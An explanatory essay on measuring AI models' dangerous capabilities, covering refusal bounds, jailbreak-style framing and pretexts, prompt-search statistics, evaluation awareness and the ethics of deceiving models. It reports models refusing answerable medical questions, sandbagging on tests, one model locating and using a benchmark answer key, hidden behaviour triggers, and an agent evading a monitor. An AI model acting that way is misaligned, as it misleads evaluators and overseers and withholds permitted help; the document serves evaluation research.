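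Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The assumption that a model would do no better on the tasks it declined than on those it attempted is reasonable only for some kinds of refusal. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers trained a model to abstain from mathematics problems when it was likely to be wrong. This cautious model mostly declined hard problems. A version that almost never abstained solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 33.6% of those the cautious model had declined.

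Safety refusals need not follow this pattern. Claude Fable 5 refused many medical questions that other models answered correctly, and a model may decline an easy hacking task because it looks dangerous. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) warns that scoring the two kinds of refusal together would confuse a gap in ability with a safety policy. An evaluator therefore needs evidence of why the model declined before ruling out the top of the range.

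Even the widest range in the table assumes that the 16 failed attempts show a lack of capability. If the model failed some of them on purpose, or would have solved them on a second try, its capability could be above 0.84. If we assume nothing about the failed attempts, the only upper bound is 1.

### Combining two frames

Frame B gives a much narrower range, because the model declined only ten tasks. The floor is 45/100, or 0.45, and the ceiling is 55/100, or 0.55.

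If θ is the same under both frames, it must lie in both ranges. Manski illustrates this with the patients of three doctors. Considered separately, the three groups' chances of survival lie between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. In the hacking example, B's range lies entirely inside A's, so A's range doesn't narrow it.

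Sometimes the ranges do not overlap. If the model attempted 95 tasks under a third frame and solved 60, its range would be 0.60 to 0.65. Unless chance explains the gap between this range and B's, at least one of the two frames must have changed how well the model performs.

Combining the ranges therefore requires that a frame change only the model's willingness. This assumption commonly fails in two ways, the first of which is that the frame adds information. If the story mentions which function contains the flaw, the 45 solutions measure what the model can do with that hint, and the floor applies only to users who could supply the hint themselves.

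A frame can also lower the quality of the answers, as some jailbreaks do, and the ceiling is then too low. If the frame makes the model fail a share L of the tasks it would otherwise solve, the model would have solved 45/(1 − L) of the 90 attempted tasks without that loss. With a loss of 10%, it would have solved 50 tasks, and the ceiling rises from 0.55 to 0.60. With a loss of 33.1%, the average Zhu and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5, the ceiling is about 0.77.

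An evaluator who suspects that the frame changes ability can allow for a limited effect. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) discusses a similar adjustment for imperfect instruments, the economists' term for variables that mostly, but not only, affect which data are missing. If frame B might shift the success rate by up to five percentage points either way, its range becomes 0.40 to 0.60.

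Comparing results task by task can raise the floor without assuming that ability is the same under both frames. Suppose the model solves four tasks under A that it fails under B. Adding these to the 45 it solves under B gives 49 different tasks, so the floor is 0.49. The evaluator needs to know only that the solutions work and that neither frame revealed them. The totals alone would not establish this floor, since 24 successes under A and 45 under B could cover anywhere from 45 to 69 different tasks. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task under each frame, or at least the number of distinct tasks solved.

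The same four tasks also cast doubt on B's ceiling of 0.55, because they show that the model can fail a task under B that it is able to do. If B's attempts include every task that the model attempted under A, then across A and B the model failed 41 tasks in every attempt and never attempted ten. Treating only those 41 as beyond its ability gives a range of 0.49 to 0.59.

The higher floor may have nothing to do with the difference in wording. The model might also have solved four new tasks in a second run of B, just because it had another try. Before crediting frame A, evaluators should compare the number of new tasks solved under it with the number solved in a repeated run of B.

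Pooling can raise scores by a large amount. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) combined 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question reduced the error rate by 54% on average compared with the best single model. Also choosing among several answers reduced it by 82%, but this calculation assumes a perfect and free way to recognise the right answer. A hacker can often test each exploit, so a pooled floor is realistic for the example. On a four-option exam, ten random guesses at a question would include the right answer 94% of the time, so pooling would mostly measure luck.

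### When the best frame is only the luckiest

Trying many frames can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose that ten frames all have a true success rate of 0.5 and that the evaluator runs each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The best frame will therefore seem to score about 57.7%, a gain of 7.7 points, even though it is no better than the others. With two frames the gain would be 2.8 points, and with 100 it would be 12.5.

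This calculation assumes the frames' errors are independent, but the frames share the same tasks, so an unusually hard set will lower all the scores together without favouring any one frame. If the correlation between the frames' errors is 0.75, the expected gain falls by half, to 3.8 points. Running four times as many tasks would also halve it.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects model rankings in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

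The bias matters when an evaluator claims that one frame is better than another or predicts a frame's score on new tasks. It does not matter for the count of tasks already solved, because an exploit found by luck still works, so "more is better" holds for that count. An evaluator could therefore report a pooled floor of 0.49 for these 100 tasks, but would be wrong to predict that the model will solve 49% of the next 100 with any single frame.

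An evaluator can avoid bias in a frame's reported score by using half the tasks to choose the frame and the other half to score it. Suppose frame B solves 23 of the first 50 tasks and frame A solves 12. If B then solves 22 of the other 50, the evaluator reports 22/50, or 0.44. Luck on the first half cannot raise this score, so it is an unbiased estimate for B, but its standard error is about 0.07 because it uses only 50 tasks.

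Xu and colleagues used such splits to test a correction that keeps all the data. The correction repeatedly draws smaller samples of tasks, ranks the models on each, and measures how far the top model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score on one half of the tasks differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points. The correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

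Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the problem with prompts instead of models, using automatic methods to search for good prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score, depending on the subject and search method.

Luck probably explains less than half of that gap. Their reference gives some weight to every prompt that survived the search, and with their settings, a prompt scoring 40% gets only about 5% more weight than one scoring 35%. The reference is therefore close to an average over those prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than average. They also repeatedly chose the best prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on another, which gives a cleaner comparison. Those scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best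 prompt's original score. Even that difference may slightly overstate the luck, since choosing with fewer questions sometimes picks a worse prompt.

Using only one prompt is not a safe alternative. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tried about 40 prompts per task on six embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search and similar uses. The standard prompt sometimes scored near the bottom of the range and sometimes near the top. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their standard ones. These small models do not write answers, so the effect may differ in size for the models in dangerous-capability tests.

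### Frames that nobody has tried

A frame that the evaluator didn't think of may be better than the best one tested. The chance of this is easy to calculate if the tested and untested frames are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determined which ones the evaluator tested. This would be true if, for example, someone wrote 20 frames and picked 19 at random to test.

Suppose that there are k tested frames and m new ones, and that no two have the same score. Each of the k + m frames is then equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the highest belongs to a new frame is

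m/(k + m).

With 19 tested frames and one new one, the chance that the new frame beats every tested one is 1/20, or 5%. With 1,000 new frames, the chance that at least one does is 1,000/1,019, or 98%. To keep that chance at 5%, the evaluator would have to test 19,000 frames. With only frames A and B tested, a single new frame would have a one-in-three chance of beating both.

The formula does not estimate how much better the new frame would be. If all the frames have the same true success rate, the highest score is due to chance and does not show a new ability. The formula also applies only before the evaluator sees the scores. If the best tested frame solves 99 of 100 tasks, a new one can beat it only by solving all 100. Ties are common on a test with 100 tasks, so a strict win is less likely than the formula predicts.

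Exchangeability is a strong assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026), a paper about using models to label data, treats it as a property that researchers must build into a study rather than assume. Evaluators who try their most promising frames first violate it, though the remaining frames may then be less likely to produce the highest score.

Attackers violate the assumption that frames are drawn at random from the evaluator's list, and they do so in the more dangerous direction. They keep a story that partly worked, change the part that failed and try again, and they copy successful frames from one another. After 1,000 attempts, an attacker may have developed the best earlier frames into one that the evaluator's procedure would hardly ever have produced. Even testing 19,000 random frames would not give a 5% limit against that kind of search.

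### Forecasting the strongest of many prompts

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of rare floods, can help predict how likely the most effective untested prompt is to produce a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply it to harmful answers. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that a single answer will show the behaviour. A prompt that has failed in every attempt may still have a p of one in 1,000, so failed prompts are informative.

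They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For the strongest prompts, the theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts that are rarer than any they tested.

For example, suppose the strongest 1% of prompts in a test of 1,000 have a p of at least 0.1%, and the strongest 0.1% have a p of at least 1%. When prompts become ten times rarer, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. On a straight line, −ln p falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The strongest prompt in 10,000 would then have a p of about 4.6%, and the strongest in 100,000 about 13%.

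The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the strongest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Even within that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But such a forecast is more useful than knowing only that some untested prompt will probably be stronger.

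Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but only a stand-in for useful help. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword. These results mainly concern the model's willingness to answer, and a keyword does not show that the instructions work. The same method could in principle forecast success on hacking tasks, where an evaluator can run each exploit to see whether it works.

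The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Another model wrote all the test prompts for dangerous substances from standard instructions, so the forecasts estimate what a larger batch from that model would achieve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the tested model's responses, and that their study did not cover this. Extreme-value forecasts can therefore account for more attempts, but not for an attacker who tries new kinds of prompts.

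Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of rare harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model would need. They steered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the steered model's. An answer that the steered model is 1,000 times more likely to write therefore counts as one-thousandth of an occurrence.

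In the same study, rewording a request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A measurement under one frame may therefore be a poor guide to behavior under another. Repeated sampling also revealed harmful answers that a single attempt missed. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74.0% had received at least one.

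The 74.0% depends on an AI judge being right about very rare cases. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. That error rate would be negligible in an ordinary test, but evaluators who search for rare successes need to check the answers the judge flags.

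A forecast also works only if the strongest prompts follow a regular pattern. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to create that pattern by training a model so that a small test accurately predicts its worst cases. This might help a developer, but an outside evaluator usually has to test the model as it is.

### A ceiling on capability

So far, the only general ceiling on what a model can do is 1, because it might have failed some attempts on purpose. A lower ceiling requires an assumption about how much ability the test brings out. Let r be the share of all tasks that the model solves in the test, and let e be the smallest share of its real ability that the test could have brought out. If the model can really solve a share C of the tasks, then r is at least eC, so

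C ≤ r/e.

Under frame A, r is 0.24. If the test brings out at least 40% of the model's ability, the ceiling is 0.24/0.4, or 0.60.

This adapts a result that Chen and colleagues proved for estimating what share of a set of items has some property, such as what share of comments are toxic, from a model's labels alone. If the model flags 24% of comments and catches at least 40% of the toxic ones, then at most 60% of the comments are toxic. In the adaptation, tasks that the model can solve replace toxic comments, and solving a task replaces flagging a comment. The paper's ceiling also has the form r/a, but there a is the least share caught, not the attempt rate.

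The two numbers are both 0.4 under frame A only by coincidence. The attempt rate could serve as e only if two conditions hold. Tasks the model can solve must be at least as common among those it attempted as among those it declined, and every failed attempt must show a real lack of ability. A model that declines easy but dangerous-looking tasks breaks the first condition, and a sandbagging model breaks the second.

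The ceiling depends heavily on e. If the test brings out at least 80% of the model's ability, the ceiling is 0.30. If it might bring out only 24%, the ceiling is 1, so the test rules out nothing.

Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the corresponding share on separate data with known true answers. This is possible for toxic comments, because people can label a sample by hand. But to do the same for capability, an evaluator would already need to know everything the model can do, which is what the test was meant to find out.

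Model organisms are only a partial substitute, since a method that works on them may recover much less from a model that hides its ability in another way. Past underestimates are also only a partial substitute. Judging by later gains, the original tests brought out at most 43% of the ability on InterCode-CTF and at most 5% on one part of CyberSecEval 2. These figures are upper limits on e, because later evaluators might find still more ability, but the formula needs a lower limit.

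If r is exactly 0, the ceiling is 0 for any positive e, however small, so the result depends entirely on the claim that the test would have brought out at least some of the ability. But a model that fails all 100 tasks in a test could still have a true r of up to about 3% at 95% confidence, and dividing that by 0.4 raises the ceiling to about 7%.

Testing more frames doesn't automatically justify a higher e. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated answers alone, however many, place no limit on the true share, because the answers may all be wrong for the same reason. A sandbagging model could fail under 100 different frames because it recognises the same test software each time, and those 100 failures would be little better evidence than one.

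### Differences between tests and real use

A model may also show more or less of its ability in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for this gap. Let P_T be the model's average score on a set of tasks in contexts that look like tests, and let P_D be its average score on the same tasks in contexts that look like real use, or deployment. The Evaluation Differential is

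ED = P_T − P_D.

The difference between a model's performance in tests and in ordinary use is negative if the model holds back during tests and positive if it does better in them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 likely showed a positive difference on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model guessed which benchmark it was working on, found the answer key and used it, which it could not have done with an ordinary user's question.

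Averaging test-like and realistic runs together cannot reveal the differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One solves every task in test-like contexts and none in realistic ones, so its ED is 1. The other solves half the tasks in each, so its ED is 0. If half of the runs use each kind of context, the pooled score of both models is

(P_T + P_D)/2 = 1/2.

Two models with different differentials can have the same pooled score, so the pooled score alone is not enough to calculate ED. More runs would not help, because the two models would still have the same average.

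The hacking example shows the same problem with less extreme numbers. If frame A looks like a test and frame B looks like real use, then ED is 0.24 − 0.45, or −0.21, and the pooled score is 0.345. A model that scored 0.345 under both frames would have the same pooled score but an ED of zero. A pooled score of 0.345 is consistent with any ED from −0.69 to 0.69.

Even when the differential is large, the 24 solutions under frame A prove that the model can solve those tasks. But a developer would be wrong to claim from A's score of 0.24 that the model would solve at most 30% of such tasks in real use, because it solves 45% under B. Vishwarupe and colleagues call such claims "inverted", since the test seems to support a limit that the model exceeds in deployment.

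To estimate the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in test and deployment contexts, with the same scoring rule, and then removing possible signs of a test one at a time. People who don't know which version is which can check whether the contexts are easy to tell apart. If nobody can build a believable deployment version, the auditors should report the differential as undetermined. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it undetermined for SWE-bench Verified because Anthropic's evidence of evaluation awareness there did not include such a comparison.

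A test can miss capabilities even when the differential (ED) is zero. A model that refuses the same 60 tasks in tests and in ordinary use has an ED of zero, but it may solve many of them for someone with a more convincing pretext. The realistic contexts for a dangerous-capability evaluation therefore have to include those that a determined attacker would create, as well as those of a typical user.

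## What dangerous-capability evaluators do and where they disagree

Most published guidance on dangerous-capability evaluations tells evaluators to find out what an attacker could get from a model, but rarely specifies which stories or pretexts to try. Evaluators broadly agree that a refusal is not evidence of inability, but they disagree about how to get past refusals and whether it is worth lying to the model.

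### Current rules on elicitation

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve their set-up on one set of tasks and then measure the model on another. Refusals and software bugs count as spurious failures, which evaluators must remove from the final result. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, work around the failure and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, stay in the score if the evaluators have already tried to reduce them on the first set of tasks.

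Counting refusals as successes is the most cautious option. With the plain wording in the opening example, the model solved 24 tasks and declined 60, so it would score 0.84, the worst-case ceiling calculated earlier. In a guide to its evaluation resources, METR warns that this method can overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators mistake real failures for spurious ones.

The guidelines come closest to discussing frames when they list wrong assumptions that models make about a task's context. A model may assume that a very hard task must contain a mistake, or it may wait for approval from a person who isn't there. An accurate description of the test can correct both assumptions, so these examples support giving the model more information, not false information.

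UK AISI's protocol is a checklist that its teams share. According to its summary, evaluators should fix egregious failures, try every prompting technique that could help, and report both negative and positive results. They should also consider how attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. In the exercise that led to Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with the developers' cybersecurity filters off. UK AISI says it allowed internet access to match what a capable human attacker could use.

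The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) has more detailed requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also fund enough engineering work to find refusals and bugs that could artificially lower the results. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators should get the same kind of access, but developers don't need to use them if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if they can't find anyone qualified.

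*Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators adjust prompts to reduce refusals and record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. It is meant for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests, mostly in question-and-answer format. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

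| Guidance | Refusals | Sandbagging | Attacker effort | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | Fix them or count them as successes | Optional check on a password-locked model | Whatever moderate further work on the model could achieve | Evaluators declare that it is large enough |
| UK AISI's summary | Covered only by the general rule on egregious failures | Not mentioned | Depends on the attacker's skill and resources | Not mentioned |
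| EU code's appendices | Find those that lower the results | Minimise the risk | At least match likely misusers | Required when comparing a new model with one already judged safe |
| International network | Adjust prompts and search the logs | Report signs of evaluation awareness | Depends on the purpose of the test | Not covered |

None of these four texts tells evaluators to try roles, fiction or false pretexts, though terms like "prompt engineering" could include all three. An evaluator who improved only the plain instructions and one who tried 50 stories could both say they had done prompt engineering, but their tests would give very different evidence about what attackers could get from a model.

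### What developers report

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and rewrote prompts after studying the failures. OpenAI also reported using helpful-only versions of GPT-5, but did not say in which tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks and multi-turn prompts, but the comparison lists no helpful-only version. The other five developers, including Meta and xAI, reported nothing about elicitation.

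These entries describe tests of particular models, not the developers' standing policies, and practice has since changed. Meta's 2026 report on its Code World Model included refusal rates, and Anthropic searched Mythos 5's transcripts for sandbagging. The comparison does not mention roles or pretexts for any developer.

Google DeepMind has also tried to measure how much work AI would save an attacker. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) chose typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the stages that had required the most resources from attackers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they suggest measuring, among other things, how much expertise an attacker still needs when using the model, judged partly by how complicated the prompts must be. This measure would be useful in a framing test,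 since a story that only an expert could write helps fewer attackers than one that anybody could copy.

Elicitation matters most when a low score would justify fewer precautions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for its cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI delayed public access, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). A better prompt could not raise Astra's rating, because "Critical" is the top level. For a model that scores just below a threshold, a better prompt could change how the developer releases it.

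### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a measured score and the level that would require precautions. It allows for ability that the test missed and for later improvements in prompts and tools. METR's (2025) template for developers' safety frameworks includes both state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

Suppose a developer would add safeguards if a model could solve half of a set of hacking tasks. If the developer assumes that the test might miss half of the model's ability, it should add them at a measured score of 25%. That margin would have been slightly too small for InterCode-CTF, where later work raised the score 2.3-fold, and far too small for the buffer-overflow tasks in CyberSecEval 2, where the score rose 20-fold. But to allow for a 20-fold increase, the developer would have to add safeguards at a score of 2.5%, which a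 weak model might reach by luck.

The size of the margin should depend on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for ways to improve the model's performance. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could find one by trying 100 strategies, so the margin has to cover that possibility. METR also suggests asking another team to try, and comparing the projected performance with what the model later achieves.

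### Misuse by people and danger from the model itself

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get a model to do by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model itself might become if something in real use triggered behaviour that did not appear in the test.

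To estimate the most that people could achieve by misusing a model, a developer can hire a red team at least as capable as the likely misusers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model. The contractors could not match all future AI researchers. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as new methods appear and respond if the risk rises. It cannot do this reliably for an open-weight model, because people have their own copies.

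A model may be hiding its ability. To estimate the upper limit of the danger from the model itself, the developer therefore tests a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could, for example one trained to perform the dangerous task.

Role prompts, fiction and claimed purposes mainly help with the human limit, because attackers can use them too. Falsely telling a model that it is deployed is more relevant to the other limit, since it imitates a condition that might unlock hidden behaviour. But the actual trigger could be almost anything, such as the indentation that unlocked Oak in the auditing game. Testing a set of frames can show that a trigger exists, but finding none is weak evidence about triggers outside the set.

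### Training away the need for frames

One view is that developers don't need most framing tests if they test a helpful-only model and then train it on the dangerous task. Redwood Research argues that a reluctance to cause harm would affect many kinds of task, so helpful-only training that includes some dangerous tasks should remove most of that reluctance. But sandbagging might affect only a few strategically important tasks, so removing it may require training on those specific tasks. If the training works, the evaluator doesn't have to guess which story would persuade the model or convince it that nobody is testing it.

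Fairly strong evidence supports this approach. Giving a model an expert role did little to improve the accuracy of answers it was already willing to give, and claiming a purpose for a request mostly affected whether the model refused, which a helpful-only model rarely does. Training also recovered the abilities of both sandbagging models in the auditing game.

But developers may not have enough suitable tasks for training. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the other five. If the model sandbags on one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is not trained on it. If it sandbags on two, there is still a 22% chance that both are in the test set. Training on the other tasks may not help, as Oak showed.

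A second difficulty is that human examples may be worse than the model's own work. In tests on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training a model to imitate the experts could therefore make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning needs no examples but requires graders who can recognise good work. Redwood Research notes that a grader can spend a week assessing something an AI agent produced in five minutes, so grading becomes a serious obstacle mainly when models are far better than people at the task. Some tasks are already difficult to judge, such as manipulating a model's internal activity to fool a detector. Nobody knows how well a capable model should do at that, so a poor result might not look suspicious.

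In these cases, searching more widely for prompts could find ability that training misses, as it did when Mythos 5 tried to evade a monitor. The prompt that helped there was not a story, which is a reason to search many kinds of prompts and not only frames.

Prompts that use role-play, fiction or a false pretext are also an easy way to check whether fine-tuning failed to bring out some of a model's ability. If a story gets the original model to solve a task that the fine-tuned one cannot, one verified solution is enough to show that it did. A developer with full access therefore has good reason to try a few such prompts, even if it expects them to add nothing.

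### Testing without a helpful-only model

Many outside evaluators can use only the public version of a model. They can't remove its refusals or switch off the provider's filters, so changing the prompt is one of the few ways to learn what the model could do without these safeguards. Most attackers face the same limits, so varying the framing is a realistic way to test a released product. A single plain prompt would mainly measure how the product responds to attackers who state their aims openly.

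Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, show how much researchers can learn from a public test. They used four-choice questions to measure what 12 commercial models knew about chemical and biological topics. An AI red team then pressured the models over several turns, adapting to their answers. They separately graded how useful the models' answers would be to someone planning harm. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they resisted pressure. When strongly resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable than those of other models, so a high refusal rate would have been a poor guide to their ability.

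A public test shows only what its own prompts achieved. Grading the answers safely and accurately is also hard, because evaluators can't try out a recipe for a weapon as they can run a program. On a 100-point scale, the AI judge in *FUSE* rated answers 18.4 points more harmful than human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

Access to models with their filters off would solve more of the problem than additional stories. UK AISI's tests show that outside evaluators can get this access, and developers are asked to provide it under the EU code. Where they don't, a varied set of frames is still much better than one prompt. The set should include the two controls described earlier: an irrelevant frame of the same length and a plain prompt with the same hints.

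### The costs of deceiving models

Even if attackers lie, evaluators have reason to do so rarely, because using the same lie often could make it ineffective. Suppose that 1% of a model's conversations are tests, that 20% of the tests falsely state that the model is deployed, and that 0.1% of real conversations include the same statement. Out of 100,000 conversations, 200 tests and 99 real conversations would contain it. If a model had learned these frequencies, the statement should raise its estimate of the probability that it is being tested from 1% to 67%.

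If only 1% of tests contained the statement, the probability would be about 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that deceptive tests have made models more suspicious in this way. But models can learn about tests from published papers and transcripts, and a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 recognised wording from published studies. The EU code limits another way models might learn about tests by forbidding signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission.

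A capable agent may also discover the lie by examining its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's research. The institute had taken measures to prevent this. An agent that has worked out it is inside a testing organisation has little reason to believe it is helping an ordinary customer.

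A false pretext can make a result harder to interpret because it may change both how hard the model tries and whether it refuses. If the model notices the deception, the evaluator may measure its response to being deceived rather than its capability.

Whether deceiving a model can wrong it is harder to settle, partly because nobody has established whether models have interests of their own. For research with people, the American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers must also explain the deception to participants afterwards. An AI model usually keeps no memory of the test, so a later explanation would do little for it. Even if models have no interests, developers have a practical reason to be honest with them. A developer may one day need a model to believe a true statement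 about an emergency, and regular lying would make that statement less credible.

The best reply to the objection that evaluators shouldn't lie to models is that real attackers do. Those in the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, claimed to be doing defensive security work. If evaluators refused to test such claims, they would stay honest but leave the people the evaluation is supposed to protect at greater risk.

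But evaluators can test many of these claims by making them true, as Erdem did by authorising attacks on his own server. An evaluator could set up a real university exercise instead of inventing one, or present a story openly as fiction. Developers can also compare results from the deceptive prompt with those from an honest request to a helpful-only model. Evaluators can then reserve deception for cases where a safety decision depends on the result and honest alternatives have not answered the question. In those cases, a small random sample of tasks may be enough to measure the effect.

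### What another team might find

A team can also underestimate a model because its members share assumptions. Crowdsourced elicitation invites outsiders to compete for the best result. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, tried this in two hacking competitions in March 2025. For the first, they chose 20 challenges and expected AI to solve about half, based on tests of one of their own agents. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven competing agents each solved 19. The total prize money was $7,500.

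In the second competition, an outside team's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while the best of Palisade's three agents solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to interact with other machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. If Palisade had been the only evaluator, it would have measured an 8% success rate instead of 32%. The teams brought their own agents, so differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap.

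More effort did not always produce a better score. One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 challenges in the first competition. The second team prompted the model to inspect each task carefully, avoid guessing the answer and use tools that were easier for it. The team's description mentions no role or story.

Recruiting the right people may be difficult. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that develop hacking agents, and none accepted, although another company and three individuals volunteered. Public competitions are also unsuitable for some dangerous tasks, because a successful prompt for weapons development could spread to attackers. UK AISI, which also runs its own tests, announced a bounty in 2024 for new evaluations and agent software from outsiders. For the most sensitive tasks, vetted teams could work separately on the same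 model and compare results only at the end.

### What evaluators should report

To interpret a framing test, readers need to know how the evaluators searched and what they counted. The table lists what a report should include, using the plain prompt (A) and the heist story (B) as an example. Entries for details the example did not specify are invented.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the example |
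|---|---|---|
| Frames tried | The full text of every frame, including those that failed, and the number of attempts with each | A and B, one attempt per task with each |
| Refusals | Separate counts for the model, the provider's filter and service errors, with vague answers marked | A: 60 declined, 45 by the model and 15 by the filter. B: 10 declined, all by the model |
| Filters | Whether they were on, and which version of the model the evaluators used | On; public version |
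| Selection rule | How the evaluators chose the reported result, and on which tasks | All tasks solved under either frame: 49 of 100. B alone, on the 50 tasks not used to choose it: 22 of 50 |
| Assumed gap | The smallest share of the model's ability that the test is assumed to have brought out, with reasons | At least 80%, which gives a ceiling of 61% |

Publishing only the successful frame would hide how many others the evaluators tried. The international network recommends recording discarded settings as well as final ones, and keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the reported score. It suggests reserving about 20% to 30% of tasks for the final score, but says the number of tasks reserved matters more than the percentage. If evaluators reserved 25 of 100 tasks, a score near 45% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, too large to tell two similar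 frames apart.

The number of attempts also affects a model's score. UK AISI's main published statistic is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A model that tries each task under two frames has had at least two attempts, so its combined score should not appear beside another model's single-attempt score without an explanation.

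Counting a model's refusals separately from responses blocked by the provider can change the apparent cause of a low score. In the most extreme case in *FUSE*, the provider's filter silently dropped 78.6% of responses. Counting these as the model's own refusals would have wrongly attributed the filter's effect to the model's training.

The assumed gap is the hardest item to justify, but leaving it out and using the score as an upper limit on capability assumes that the gap is zero. In the example, lowering the assumed share from 80% to 50% would raise the ceiling to 98%. Stating the number lets readers dispute it and lets a second team test it by looking for solutions that the first team missed.
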